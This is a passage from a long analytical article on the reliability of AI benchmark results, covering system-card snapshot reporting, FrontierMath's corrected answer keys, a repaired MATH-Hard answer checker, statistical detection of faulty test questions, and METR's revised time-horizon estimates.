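This is the cautious choice for a safety decision. Anthropic wants to establish that a model is below a danger threshold, and underestimating the model's abilities could mean releasing it with too little protection, whereas overestimating them leads to some unnecessary precautions. Helpful-only versions are useful for the same reason. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it could have answered correctly, and an attacker might later find a way around the refusals.

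Picking the highest score also adds an upward bias, as with the best of Astra's six ARC-AGI-3 runs. If five snapshots are equally capable and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points above their true level on average. This bias is not a problem when the purpose is to set an upper limit, but it can distort comparisons between models, because testing more snapshots raises the expected highest score even if capability is the same.

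Outsiders who try to reproduce such a result can test only the released model. If they get a lower score, they can't tell whether Anthropic made a mistake, used a stronger snapshot, or used a helpful-only version that answers questions the released model refuses. Anthropic also found that some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work, so a list of the highest scores may combine results from several of them. Naming the snapshot beside each score would solve much of this, even if Anthropic never released the snapshot.

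The same policy appears in the cards for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. In the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, Anthropic instead writes that all results come from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it states otherwise. This default is clearer, but there are still exceptions in the risk sections, where Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Mythos Preview for some analyses.

### Tracking the cards from outside

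A company decides what goes into its own changelog, so an independent record is a useful check. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policy documents and sends alerts when they change, keeps one for some system cards. It gives each stored copy a version number, a capture time and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character will almost certainly change the hash. Someone with an old copy of a card can therefore check whether it is the file ConductAtlas captured, if they know how the service computes the hash. The hash does not show what changed, and the capture time is only as reliable as ConductAtlas itself.

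ConductAtlas' written summaries are less dependable than its stored copies. Its *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) lists 251 modified sentences and one added sentence, and rates the change as low severity. The service captured one version on 8 July and a different one on 14 July. It reports that Anthropic added a changelog with an entry dated 10 July, which is plausible because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 had no changelog when it came out on 30 June. But ConductAtlas gives the date it detected the change, 14 July, as the date the change took effect.

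The count of 251 is harder to believe. In its record of the two versions, ConductAtlas (2026) notes that both are PDFs and "cannot be text-compared", so it is unclear where the number came from. The summary attributes many of the changes to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. Most are probably a side effect of the new changelog. An extra page at the front shifts every later page number, and software that extracts text from a PDF often mixes page numbers into the surrounding sentences. A corrected score would be easy to miss among hundreds of such differences. ConductAtlas found no apparent change to the safety findings, but it doesn't show a comparison that readers could use to confirm this, or report what Anthropic corrected on 10 July.

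Another alert was false. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI revised the system card for GPT-5 on 5 September 2026. The comparison on the same page shows changes only in the "Keep reading" links to other OpenAI articles, where a new article about Astra's safety had replaced an older one. ConductAtlas was also tracking a web page of 14 sentences, far too short to be the full card. ConductAtlas did add that the safety assessment was unchanged, but a customer who counted alerts would conclude that OpenAI had revised a year-old document two days after launching Astra.

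Comparing the editions directly works better. The first and March editions of the Opus 4.6 card differ in the ways Anthropic lists for OSWorld, MMMU-Pro, the safety commitment and the score for several agents. Readers can make this comparison because Anthropic gives each edition a new file address instead of replacing the old file. The 10 February version of the Opus 4.6 card (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026) has a third address, and the first edition of the Sonnet 4.6 card (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026), which has no changelog, also has its own.

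Old editions can stay online because they have separate addresses, but Anthropic could still remove them, and readers have to know where to look. Anthropic's overview of recent models links each summary to one card, not to a history of editions. Anthropic's own references can also be inconsistent. The March edition of the Sonnet 4.6 card links to the Opus 4.6 card at two different addresses, presumably for two editions. Elsewhere, Anthropic uses a short, readable link for the Opus 4.5 card, which probably leads to the current edition. Like a model alias, such a link is convenient for most readers, but anyone quoting a score needs a saved copy or the address of the exact edition.

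One independent site has a plain-text version of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), including the changelog of 11 June. Plain text is much easier to compare than a PDF, but readers have to trust that whoever converted the document copied the figures correctly.

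## FrontierMath version 2, after errors were found in 42% of problems

Anthropic's corrections mostly changed scores by less than a point. But when Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro went from 50% to 82% on the main set of problems, and nearly all of the rise seems to have come from the changes to the test.

### Tiers, private problems and OpenAI's access

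Version 1 of FrontierMath had 350 original problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. The other 50, in Tier 4, are research-level. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. Software compares that answer with the stored one. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

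Epoch AI has made only 12 problems public. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose the funding, which many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about.

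Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that before the repair, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, compared with 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

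These restrictions also meant that few people outside Epoch AI, its reviewers and OpenAI could check the answer key for mistakes, whereas anyone can check the answer key of a public benchmark.

### From one problem in twenty to 42%

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported at launch that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. That estimate was far too low, and bad luck in the sampling can't explain it. If 42% of problems are faulty and reviewers catch every fault, a random sample of 20 will contain at most one faulty problem about three times in 10,000. Either the reviewers missed most of the errors, or the problems that Epoch AI added later were much worse. The first seems likelier, because a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. No model at the time solved more than 2% of the problems, so a model's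 disagreement with the answer key was only weak evidence of an error.

By January 2026 models were good enough for their answers to be informative. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* has a changelog entry from that month about two faulty Tier 4 problems and a faulty public problem called PLD1. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged "fatal errors in about a third of problems" and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It promised new scores after a thorough human review, and released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the totals:

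| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Private problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 290, 285 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 48, 41 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 338, 326 |

The corrected and removed problems add up to 147 of 350, or 42%. (Confusingly, 338 is both the number of private problems in version 1 and the total number of problems in version 2.)

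Epoch AI's notice does not define a fatal error, but its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), calls the faults "small but critical". That fits a test marked by exact comparison, where one slip in the stored answer or the wording can cause every correct solver to be marked wrong. In PLD1, a public example, Epoch AI had misstated the problem, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written, 281718171540. An answer like that is hard to guess, so several models agreeing on it is good evidence that the fault is in the problem. Epoch AI fixed the wording but did not change the scores on the public set, since that set is only for illustration.

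The final share of faulty problems, 42%, is higher than the third that the AI review had flagged by May. A third of 350 is about 117 problems, so at least 30 more turned up later, and more than that if the human reviewers rejected any of the earlier flags. The AI review was still under way in May and may have found the additional faults, or the human reviewers may have noticed faults that the AI had missed.

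### Scores before and after

The clearest comparison is for GPT-5.4 Pro. Its old scores come from Epoch AI, and its new ones from Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter tracking benchmark results. The GPT-5.5 figures are the ones usually quoted. The counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Problems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 50% (145 of 290) | 82.5% (235 of 285) |
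| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 38% (18 of 48) | 58.5% (24 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35% (17 of 48) | 73% (30 of 41) |

Removing bad problems raises a score even if the model solves nothing new. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would be 44% of the 41 remaining problems, assuming none of them was on a removed problem. The rest of the rise comes from six more correct answers. On Tiers 1–3, removals account for less than one percentage point of the rise, and 90 more correct answers account for the rest.

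Those 90 answers probably don't mean that GPT-5.4 Pro had improved. Between 29 and 31 of the private Tier 4 problems were sound in version 1, depending on whether the 12 corrected ones include the two public problems. If the model earned all its points on sound problems, it was already solving 58% to 62% of them, about the same as its 58.5% on version 2. The same calculation for Tiers 1–3 gives 84% to 90%, slightly above the version 2 score. A model can sometimes match the stored answer to a faulty problem, so the assumption may not hold exactly, but the figures are consistent with no change in the model's ability.

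The corrections alone can't explain GPT-5.5's rise from 35% to 73%. The new score looks about right, since The Decoder's headline put the model 13 points behind Claude Fable 5's 88%, or at about 75%. The old score is at least possible, since 17 correct answers out of 48 is about 35%. But adding all 12 corrected problems to those 17 gives only 29 correct answers, and the model got 30. At least one of the new correct answers must therefore be to a problem that Epoch AI had not changed, and probably several are, unless GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem. A luckier run or different settings could account for this.

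Epoch AI wrote at the launch that scores were higher across the board on version 2 and that model rankings were similar. "Similar" is a fair description, although GPT-5.4 Pro went from one problem ahead of GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 to six behind, if the 35% is right. With 41 problems, each score has a standard error of 7 to 8 points, so even the new gap of 15 points is weak evidence about which model is better.

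This kind of error tends not to change the rankings of models, because a wrong answer key takes a point from every model that solves the problem, but it does change the gaps between them. Suppose two models solve 85% and 95% of sound problems. If only 58% of the test is sound and neither model scores on the rest, their scores will be about 49% and 55%, and a ten-point difference will appear as about six points.

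### Conclusions that relied on version 1

Epoch AI had drawn conclusions about the limits of AI from these scores. In October 2025 it published "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models", an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, which reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The audit later left 58% of version 1 unchanged. The two percentages may be close by coincidence, and some of the solved problems may have been faulty. But when models keep failing the same problems, the cause could be either the limit of their ability or an answer key that rejects correct answers. To find out whether the models of October 2025 could have passed 70%, Epoch AI would have to run them repeatedly on version 2.

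The estimate for Tier 4 has held up less well. When GPT-5.4 came out, Epoch AI counted 20 private Tier 4 problems that at least one model had solved in at least one run. GPT-5.4 Pro alone is now credited with solving 24.

Four days after announcing that a third of the problems seemed to be faulty, Epoch AI published a finding that Anthropic's Claude models underperform at mathematics relative to their general ability. In June, Claude Fable 5 took first place on the repaired benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The earlier finding was about older models, and Epoch AI had already noted that the gap might be closing, so the new result does not refute it. It is also unclear how much the faulty problems contributed to the finding. If they lowered the scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models equally, the finding may still hold.

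### How Epoch AI handled the repair

Readers had a month's warning that the scores were unreliable. Epoch AI then gave the new test its own version label and kept the old results online on a page marked "v1, old", so a reader who finds a figure of 38% can still look up what it referred to. On 17 November the version 2 changelog still had only the entry of 12 June, so scores from June and the autumn, including those in OpenAI's Astra announcement, refer to the same problems.

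The changelog, however, gives the number of corrected problems without separating wrong stored answers from badly worded questions or listing old and new scores side by side. Epoch AI can't describe private problems in detail, but it could publish these figures without revealing the problems.

If a model hasn't been rescored, re-marking its answers is enough to correct for a wrong key, but not for a badly worded question. Epoch AI dealt with both kinds of error in January. On one problem the grader was at fault, and re-marking showed that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI re-ran it, but only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two of the GPT-5.2 configurations got it right. Each problem was worth about two points. Models below the cutoff kept their zero on the second problem. The cutoff was a sensible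 way to save money and probably did no harm, but it meant that only the stronger models could gain from the re-run.

About 30 models had version 2 scores in mid-June. A model with only a version 1 score stays on the old page, and no single factor can convert its score to version 2, since GPT-5.4 Pro gained 32 points on Tiers 1–3 and 21 on Tier 4. The version 1 scores are not all comparable with each other either, because in November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens to work with and re-ran only a selection of recent, strong ones. When Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, Epoch AI marked three problems wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. The model would have scored 25% if it had solved all three.

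An old score is easy to misread without a version label. In May, the technology site Tech Jack Solutions discussed a 48% result on Tier 4 that the model's developer had presented as the highest so far. That result was well above GPT-5.4 Pro's score on version 1 but would be well below its score on version 2.

### A broken answer checker

The errors Hugging Face fixed in its Open LLM Leaderboard came from the software that read the answers. The leaderboard's MATH-Hard section has 1,324 difficult problems from school and university mathematics. The old checker looked for a fixed closing sentence, converted the answer in it to symbolic form and compared the result with the correct answer. Hugging Face found failures at all three steps. The checker missed answers that a model had put in a box instead of the expected sentence, could not read "100%", and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

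With the new checker, models solved 61 more problems on average, the 4.66-point rise mentioned earlier, but the gains varied widely. The old ranking had partly measured whether a model used the expected format. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually put answers in a box, and Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled theirs.

The MATH-Hard correction was smaller on average but changed the ranking more, because the faulty checker had penalised only some families of models. After the repair, some models climbed far up the overall table, although the top four kept their places. On FrontierMath, a wrong answer key penalised every model that could solve the problem.

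Hugging Face rescored every model, which avoided the mix of old and new results left by Epoch AI's selective reruns, but it acted more slowly. In July 2024, a user asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (invalid-access, 2024) why a large Llama model scored only 2.72, and another user suspected a fault in reading the answers. Hugging Face did not fix the problem until February 2025. It has since archived the leaderboard, so any remaining faults will probably stay in its scores.

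### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' past results to decide which questions an expert should read first. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's total score really captures everything the test measures about it, then the chance that model i answers question j correctly must have the form

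$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability and z the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, long used for human exams. Under it, a more able model has a better chance on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore also tend to do better on any other, and no two questions should be negatively correlated.

A faulty question often breaks this pattern. If the answer key is wrong, strong models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while weaker models sometimes match the key by chance. Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics for each question. The first is its average correlation with the other questions, using a version of correlation designed for right-or-wrong data. The second compares its associations with the rest of the test to what chance would produce. The third is its correlation with the total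 score. Questions with low or negative values are placed near the top of the list for review.

They used correlations between questions to flag suspicious ones in nine benchmarks, then gave experts the 50 most suspicious from each. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. One faulty question came from a Thai exam in which scanning software had apparently misread a seven as a three, leaving no correct option. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the checker accepted "$7" as the price of some ice cream but rejected "$7.00".

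The researchers also tried using a language model to screen questions before human review. OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of the ones it called invalid were in fact invalid. Human inspection found that about 30% of the questions were invalid, nearly all because the checker rejected a correct answer. Such mistakes are probably easier for a language model to spot than errors in research mathematics.

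Their account of DeepSeek-R1 shows how much such faults can affect a ranking. The model was third from the bottom on GSM8K and rose to second place after Vendrow and colleagues revised the benchmark. Truong and colleagues then found 16 invalid questions that the revision had missed. The jump may reflect a modest change in score, because the best models answer nearly every GSM8K question correctly and a few questions can separate many of them.

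Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) presents the paper's findings as broader than they were. It gives 5% as the share of benchmarks with serious flaws, but in the paper that is the approximate share of invalid questions in one benchmark, GSM8K. It also gives 84% as the method's precision across all nine benchmarks, but that was its best single result.

The method needs results from many varied models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, about twice as many models as had FrontierMath version 2 scores in June. The method also can't assess a question that every model fails, because scores that are all zero can't correlate with anything. Most FrontierMath questions must have been like this in 2024. The method can also flag a sound question if it tests a skill that strong models happen to lack.

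### Repairs that can only raise scores

The easiest way to find errors is to check the questions that strong models fail. This finds cases where a wrong answer key cost a model a point, but misses cases where the model gained a point by giving the same wrong answer as the key. Suppose ten keys are wrong, and a strong model gave the correct answer to eight of those questions and the key's wrong answer to the other two. Correcting only the errors found among its failures raises its score by eight points, while correcting all ten raises it by six. Another model that is just as good may gain less if nobody examined its failures.

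Correlations don't reveal an error in the answer key if strong models make the same error. An AI reviewer similarly tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and its flags may favour related models.

The danger of selective correction is probably small for FrontierMath. A model and an answer key that are independently wrong will rarely give the same huge number, and Epoch AI said its audit reviewed the whole benchmark, not just the problems that models failed. An honest repair of such a test should raise scores across the board, but so would a selective one. Epoch AI could largely settle which kind this was by publishing how many corrections took a point away from at least one model. Other maintainers could have experts check a random sample of the questions that strong models pass.

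Epoch AI's newer benchmark has no answer key that could contain errors. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A conjecture could still be mistranslated into Lean. Of the five AIs they tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% (two problems) and the others scored zero.

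## METR's time horizons, re-estimated and then corrected

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, corrected a mistake in the statistics that turn its test results into a "time horizon", a score in minutes or hours that is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Unlike Epoch AI's repairs to FrontierMath problems, the correction changed no questions or answers, but it cut the leading model's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. About a month earlier, METR had revised many of the same scores because of new tasks and new testing software.

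### From pass rates to hours

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon is not the time a model can work on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with METR's latest figures.

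Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates one. Each model then tries each task several times, typically eight, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a note on its statistics, METR gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

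$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Each AI model has its own h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The formula is closely related to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty.

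The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. Setting p to 0.8 gives

$$(t/h)^{\beta} = \frac{1}{0.8}-1 = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a model with h of 12 hours and β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. The model completes half of the 12-hour tasks, but its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks about a tenth as long. These values are close to the ones METR found for Claude Opus 4.6.

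The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two parameters, so the 80% figure is a poor check on the 50% figure. In a note for METR on the limits of the measure, one of the paper's main authors points out that improving on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Success on those tasks makes the fitted curve shallower, so it predicts more failures on short tasks.

### New tasks in version 1.1

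On 29 January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its time horizon estimates. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and left 102 unchanged, which raised the total from 170 to 228. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human completion time, and 13 both. The faults were common ones, such as confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and loopholes that let a model pass.

METR's comparison lists both estimates for seven models. The figures are in minutes, and the last two columns give the 95% intervals.

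| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change | Interval, 1.0 | Interval, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
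| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |

The time horizon estimates rose for the five newer models and fell for the two oldest. Every new estimate is within the model's old interval except GPT-4 1106's, which is 3.6 minutes, just below the old lower limit of 4.0.

METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 used to be 4.4 times the estimate and is now 2.3 times. The narrower intervals overstate the gain in precision, though, because they are calculated as if each task's human time were exact. METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

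### A new harness at the same time

METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move changed the harness, including the prompts, so METR ran some models under both systems to measure the effect. The figures in this table are also in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
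|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

METR concludes that the new software, Inspect, explains only a small share of the revisions, and that most of the rest comes from the new tasks and chance. The old and new software give nearly the same results on the new tasks, but their results differ more on the old ones. Changing either the software or the tasks alone lowers GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to about 6, and changing both lowers it to 5. For o3, switching to Inspect alone lowers the horizon, while switching to the new tasks alone raises it. A model's revision can't be divided uniquely between the two changes, because the effect of each depends on whether the other has already been made.

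METR compared success rates task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. It found no significant difference for Sonnet 4.5, even though that model's horizon rose by a third under Inspect. A few long tasks can move the point where the curve crosses 50% without changing the average success rate much.

A more worrying possibility is that METR's own harnesses hold models back, since developers build specialised ones for their products. METR (2026) tested this in February with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither beat METR's default harnesses on the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of these defaults, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Two models are a small sample, but the results show no sign of a gap like the one on ARC-AGI-3, where the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by more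 than 30 points.

### Why the recent trend steepened and the long one didn't

For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, which slightly understates the change. The doubling time is 21% shorter, so the growth rate is 26% higher, and the horizon grows about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

The trend steepened because the estimates at its early end fell and those at its late end rose. Between GPT-4 1106 and Opus 4.5, which came out about two years apart, the horizon grew 34-fold (5.1 doublings) by the old estimates and 89-fold (6.5 doublings) by the new ones.

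The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, from 195.8 days before the re-estimation to 196.5 after. This is limited evidence that the trend is stable, because METR had not re-estimated any model from before 2023 and used the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both versions. Those models sit at the far end of the line, where points have the most influence on its slope. The faster recent growth therefore shows up mainly as a bend in the line, and METR reports a slightly worse fit.

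The new result does not necessarily mean that AI progressed faster than METR had thought. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the two versions measure slightly different things. The new estimate of 131 days is also just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the result might vary with a completely fresh set of tasks, and the two versions share 155 tasks, counting the updated ones. This overlap makes the 34-day shift harder to attribute to chance.

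The scale may exaggerate part of the recent growth. METR's formula assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.7, during part of the period in which version 1.1 shows faster growth.

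### The 19 models that METR left out

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them in version 1.0. It says that some of the others were no longer publicly available, that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the harness, and that the rest had been so far behind the best models at release that new estimates were unlikely to affect the trend. The 14 include two early models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, which METR ran on the new tasks under Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew them.

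After a model is withdrawn, a tester that kept the model's results can still fix a scoring error or refit a curve. But it can't run the model on new tasks, so if the test changes, nobody can put the model's old score on the same scale as the new scores.

METR's long trend joins the two scales and assumes that the oldest estimates would have stayed the same if re-estimated. This is probably safe for GPT-2, because its horizon is measured in seconds and depends on SWAA, a set of 66 very short tasks, while all 73 added tasks came from another collection, HCAST. The assumption is less safe for GPT-3.5, because the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 in the comparison fell by a third or more. If the GPT-3.5 estimate had fallen too, the long trend would have been somewhat steeper.

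METR could narrow the gap by fitting all 33 models to the 102 unchanged tasks. That would need no new runs, although the estimates for strong models would be rough because that set has fewer long tasks.

### The mistaken penalty

Until 3 March 2026, METR was not choosing the h and β that best explained a model's results, as it had intended. It was choosing the values that maximised

$$C\sum_{t} w_t\left[S_t\ln p_t+(1-S_t)\ln(1-p_t)\right]-\beta^2, \qquad C=10$$

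In the sum, S is the share of attempts that the model passed on a task, p is the curve's predicted chance of success, and w is a weight that keeps families of similar tasks from counting too much. The better the curve fits, the larger the sum. The last term, which penalises steep curves, was the mistake. Statisticians use such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop noisy data from producing extreme estimates, but METR had no good reason to pull the slope toward zero, and doing so made every curve a little too shallow.

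A curve that is too shallow still has to pass near the model's actual results, so in effect it pivots around them. Suppose a strong model solves 70% of three-hour tasks, and the test has few much longer tasks. A curve through that point drops to 50% at about 12 hours if its slope is 0.6, but at about 16 hours if its slope is 0.5. The shallower slope also shortens the 80% horizon, from 1.2 hours to 1. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its curve pivots at a success rate below 50%, and flattening it shortens the 50% horizon.

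METR found that the penalty had raised its estimates of 50% horizons for strong models, lowered them for weak ones, and generally lowered its estimates of 80% horizons. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake must therefore have made progress look slightly faster than it was. Version 1.1 had just moved the trend in the same direction.

METR left the penalty in its code because that was simpler, but set C to 100,000, which makes β² negligible next to the sum.

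### Seven figures for Claude Opus 4.6

METR added Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February, less than two weeks before the fix. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* recorded the model's time horizon at the time as 870 minutes (14.5 hours). In its note on the mistake, METR also tried many other reasonable ways of analysing the results, some of which are in the table. The fourth figure is derived from a percentage in the note because METR doesn't state it directly.

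| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| With the mistaken penalty | 14 h 30 min |
| Penalty removed (the corrected figure) | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

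The strangest figure is 9 hours, which METR got by changing Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks into successes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell by a quarter, again because of the slope. The formula treats failure on a one-minute task as almost impossible for a strong model, so the fit can account for a few such failures only with a shallower curve, which crosses 50% later. Removing the penalty eliminated one cause of shallow curves but not this one.

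Giving every model the same slope avoids much of the problem. It also predicted results on held-out task families better than any other method METR tried. This is a fair argument for using 8 hours rather than 12 as the headline figure, although METR still fits a separate slope for each model.

METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks with their solutions, and leaving them out cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. For most other models the change is 5 to 10%, in either direction. This could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that mattered to the result. The longer horizon with public tasks included comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks that are all public. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had never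 completed. Many RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is good at in general, so METR suspects that the model's strength is real and that a few tasks have a large effect on the estimate.

The corrected estimate has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Every figure in the table falls within that interval, although the last one is barely inside it.

### How long the tasks really take

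The adjustment for errors in human times is the least certain of these analyses. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. With errors that large, the longest listed times tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that solve those tasks. METR added artificial error to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggests reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR warns against relying on that figure.

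Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), moved the horizons in the opposite direction. It counted people's failed attempts as evidence that the tasks take longer than the successful times suggest, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR ignores failed attempts because many failed for irrelevant reasons. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

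The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

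### A forecast that started from the old figures

On 14 January 2026, two weeks before version 1.1, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, gave 15 hours as the 20th percentile and 40 hours as the 80th. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the forecast started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, and that the long-run trend would have led to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

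Version 1.1 raised Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon only slightly, from 289 to 320 minutes, but the new doubling time affects projections much more. Projecting from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives about 26 hours with the old estimate and post-2023 doubling time, and about 45 hours with the new ones, even though no model had improved in between. The higher figure is beyond Cotra's 80th percentile.

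Cotra updated the forecast to more than 100 hours on 5 March because of Opus 4.6. The post, published two days after the correction, used the corrected time horizon of 12 hours. The old estimate of 14.5 hours would have led to the same conclusion, because Cotra relied more on a count of results than on the curve. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

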